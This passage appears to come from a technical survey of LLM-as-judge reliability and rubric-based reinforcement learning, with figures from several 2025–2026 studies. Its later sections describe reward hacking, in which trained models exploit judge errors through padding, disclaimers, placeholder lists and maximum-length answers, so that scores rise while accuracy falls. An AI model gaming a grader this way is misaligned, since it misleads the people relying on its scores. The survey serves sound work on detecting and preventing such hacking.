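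Making a judge more consistent often doesn't make it more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of criteria without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated calls on essays made the scores steadier but no closer to the human marks. Judges were off by 23 to 189 points on a 1,000-point scale.

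### Rewording without changing the meaning

A criterion's own wording can also affect the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways: with different sentence structure, with synonyms, and with the exceptions moved to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning.

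Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that rate:

$$\text{excess flips} = \text{flips after rewriting} - \text{flips on an identical rerun}$$

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
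| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

The first three columns of figures are excess flips in percentage points, and the last is the rerun rate in per cent. Without subtracting the rerun rate, GPT-5.4-mini would look sensitive to wording, even though most of its flips are ordinary randomness.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that Chen and colleagues overgeneralize when they cite this work in their survey as evidence that judges broadly fail to ignore wording. Weng and colleagues still rate that judge "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. But it flipped no more often after a policy rewrite than on a rerun, so the wording probably didn't cause those flips.

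One of Weng and colleagues' examples also shows that a stable verdict can be wrong. An agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, and a judge rated this unsafe in every run with the original policy. When the policy's exceptions were moved to the front, the judge changed its verdict to safe. They count the change as a failure, but the second verdict looks correct.

A safety policy is longer than most rubric criteria, so these rates may not apply to a checklist. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench gives a more direct comparison. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same responses with retranslated criteria, 10.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when they reran the grading with identical text. The difference is only about three points, and some retranslations may have changed the meaning slightly.

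The numbers assigned to score levels can also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of score levels without changing their descriptions, then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original scores was no higher than in a rerun with the original numbering, and often lower.

### Changes that should lower the score

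A judge that ignored the rubric would pass every test of this kind, because its verdicts would never depend on the list or the wording. Evaluators therefore also need to test changes that should alter the verdict. Weng and colleagues did this by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly using the policy.

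*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) got a much worse result on HealthBench when it reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 conversations and kept the responses the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, so the true failure rate could be lower.

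In *RubricRobustness*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged the responses instead. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones, and tracked how the scores fell on HealthBench and on WildBench, a general chatbot benchmark.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope gives the change in score per share of altered sentences, reversing a tenth of the sentences in a HealthBench response would lower its score by about four points out of 100. Irrelevant text had much less effect. More than 35% of sentences often had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter.

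This weakness may come from the rubric rather than the judge. If someone adds a paragraph about football to a response that gives the correct dose, the response still meets the criterion about the dose. Even a perfectly accurate judge would leave the score unchanged unless another criterion penalized irrelevant material, so the evaluator would need to add such a criterion.

### Running the checks with RAND's harness

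The research organization RAND has released free software for running such checks on any combination of judge and rubric. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it takes existing responses and makes altered versions:

- Some break the rubric on purpose, so the verdict should change.
- Others have different spacing or indentation, a paraphrased text, or a longer or shorter version of the same content, so the verdict should stay the same.
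- Exact copies show how much the judge varies by itself.

A person can accept, edit or reject each altered version before the judge sees it. This review matters most for long agent transcripts, where reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 versions that were meant to break the rules.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness with four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often they gave the expected score, averaged over all four. HarmBench and FORTRESS cover harmful requests and use yes/no verdicts, and PERSUADE consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6.

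| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout, three versions | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% | 35% to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrases, but the results on exact copies make this less convincing. On PERSUADE, judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones, so layout doesn't seem to be the problem there. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm than reformatting. Only HarmBench clearly fits the conclusion, and each of these benchmarks supplied just ten responses. The experiment works better as a demonstration of the software than as a ranking of judges or weaknesses.

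### RULERS: a fixed checklist with quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage method meant to prevent some of this instability.

A language model turns a written rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. Software then locks the checklist, so the judge uses the same text for every response.

Next, the judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites passages from the response. Software checks the citations against the text where it can. If a trait such as organization has four items with marks of 2, 1, 0 and 2, the response gets 5 of 8 points, or 0.625. RULERS then converts that score to the trait's scale.

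The last stage is calibration. RULERS uses 200 human-scored responses to learn how to turn the trait scores into overall scores with a spread similar to that of the human scores.

The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores agree with human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Texts | One overall score | The same, with calibration | RULERS |
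|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration explains part of the improvement, but RULERS is still far ahead of the calibrated scores on both sets of essays. It did worse than an ordinary checklist method on summaries with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, scoring 0.206 against 0.259.

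Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the benefit to accuracy is unproven. But quoted evidence does let a person check a disputed verdict without rereading the whole response.

Agreement with human scores also stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reordered or paraphrased the original rubric. RULERS still grades the whole checklist in one call, so items could still interfere with each other. But every response gets the same items in the same order, and calibration can correct some of the resulting bias. HealthBench uses a different list for each conversation, so interference could favour some responses and penalize others.

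## Rubrics as Rewards: training a model against its rubric

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. The model writes responses, a judge grades them against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training tests a rubric much more severely than evaluation does, because the model learns to produce whatever the criteria and the judge accept, including responses they accept by mistake.

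*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise in the judge's scores mostly averages out, but bias lets a model raise its score by writing whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

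### From criteria to an updated model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Their method works as follows:

1. A stronger model writes a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).
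2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges each response against the rubric.
4. The judgment becomes a single reward between 0 and 1.
5. An algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the model.

GRPO calculates an advantage for each response, where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

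If the rewards average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a response with a reward of 0.65 has an advantage of 1.5 and becomes more likely. One with a reward of 0.40 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. A criterion that all 16 responses meet, or that none meets, doesn't affect the advantages. The model therefore learns mainly from criteria it already meets some of the time, which tend to be the easier ones.

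Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of doing step 4. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion and software calculates a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

A weighted average can give partial credit to a response that makes a risky recommendation, as one of the medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and a formula gives a total dose of 780 units of bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A response that applied the formula and the patient's data correctly, then recommended the full dose, could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 32%.

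Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

In a further test, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

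| Basis for the judge's overall rating in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics were about as useful as the physicians' rubrics, but only if the model writing them had a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have an answer key.

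### Why mistakes about the best responses matter most

A rubric can misjudge bad responses without doing much harm in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why with a standard result about training that also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of that limit, the ideal trained model produces response $y$ with probability

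$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 63% of the trained model's responses come from the original model's top tenth by reward, and fewer than 0.01% from its bottom tenth. Training can therefore favour the wrong responses if the rubric's scores don't reliably separate excellent responses from merely good ones. Errors in separating terrible responses from bad ones matter much less, because the trained model hardly ever produces either.

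Zhang and colleagues therefore refined rubrics by comparing strong responses. GPT-4.1 compared the two top-scoring responses to a prompt, turned the difference between them into a criterion, and then repeated this with the new top two. For one patient with serious symptoms, two good responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The table shows results for health prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same base model.

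| Rubric used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics convey its preferences. But scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose. In longer runs, models trained on the simplest rubrics improved early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

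### Adding criteria during training

Even a carefully refined rubric can't cover every trick a model will find. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the rubric as the model changes during training. The model, also called DR Tulu, is a small research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Another model writes the initial rubrics after searching for background on each question.

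At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the agent's responses to the same question and adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalize evasions, such as copying a source word for word to guarantee that the citation matches. Software then deletes any added criterion on which all the responses score the same and keeps those with the most varied scores.

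Training raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but evolving criteria explain only a small part of the gain. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered the score by at most 2 points, although the gap grew as training went on. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training didn't necessarily mean a better score on the benchmarks.

Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores may also be risky, because a criterion that the model is starting to exploit will have varied scores too. In a later experiment with fixed rubrics, giving more weight to criteria with varied scores worked worse than leaving the weights unchanged.

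### When the reward rises and quality doesn't

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising reward reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

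Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The table shows the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, along with HealthBench scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Rejected new credits, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
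| Rejected new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Final HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising, but the panel's score levelled off at about 0.38 around step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Larger models trained with the same judge showed a similar rise in rejected credits. A judge that is wrong about one criterion in six might be tolerable in a benchmark, but here, late in training, the model mostly learned how to benefit from the judge's errors.

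The judge made three main kinds of errors, in roughly equal numbers. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as two examples when the criterion asked for three. It gave credit for things the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. It also accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of errors in almost the same proportions, but only about one-seventh as many.

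A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. The share of disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%.

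The 78.4% may overstate the damage, because the judges in the comparison without rubrics had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and mark down padding. The model had also learned some useful medicine along with the padding, and its overall quality dropped by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the training-style prompts.

Two later experiments found similar patterns. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench Hard. The score climbed to 72% when GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Responses from late in training were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the science responses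 ran to the maximum length.

To make such shortcuts less reliable, Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the criteria at each training step. This raised Claude's average score over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined after their peak, but by less.

### How adding up points changes what a model learns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames weighted sums in particular. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its HealthBench responses on two sets of criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' general consensus criteria. In reply to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires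 that a referral not be buried in long text.

Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is far easier to learn. The researchers confirmed this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

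Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives points for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. In a group of three criteria, if the model meets two of them half the time each, independently, then meeting the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the response does something such as delay urgent care.

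With ProRubric, the conversation-specific score reached 35.0 and the consensus score 36.8. Both were higher than with the weighted sum but still far below the original model's 54.1. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Judging the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits the success of implicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Qian and colleagues found that the choice between flat and tree scoring made little difference to which of two finished responses won. The choice can matter much more in training, because the model adapts to the scoring rule. Subscores can help detect this adaptation. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some subscores steadily fell during training while the total rose.

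### Keeping the test separate from the reward

A rubric used in training, or one close to it, loses much of its value as a test, because a high score may only show that the model has learned to satisfy the training rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, neither set of HealthBench criteria served as the reward, yet only the general set showed that the answers had become worse. Held-out criteria therefore need to cover what the training rubric misses, such as false claims, irrelevant material and whether the main advice is easy to find.

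It also helps to use a different judge, preferably from another company. In the same experiment, scores on the consensus criteria also fell under a judge from the same family as the training judge, but by less. But a different judge using the same rubric can't detect what the rubric omits, so some comparisons should be done without a rubric. Those comparisons may need more than one judge, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's science answers about 1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred them about 90% of the time.

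The evidence for human spot checks is less direct, since all three exploitation experiments used models for their independent ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. Each panel member had a macro-F1 of about 0.80, similar to the agreement between human graders. But the responses in that check came from older GPT-4 models, not models trained to exploit a rubric.

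A human check can be small and still be useful. Suppose people compared 100 random pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the original model's response in 78. The margin of error would be about 8 points, so the result would show that training had made the responses worse overall. To find out why, they could check criteria that the training judge had only recently started marking as met. Late in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about two-thirds of these.
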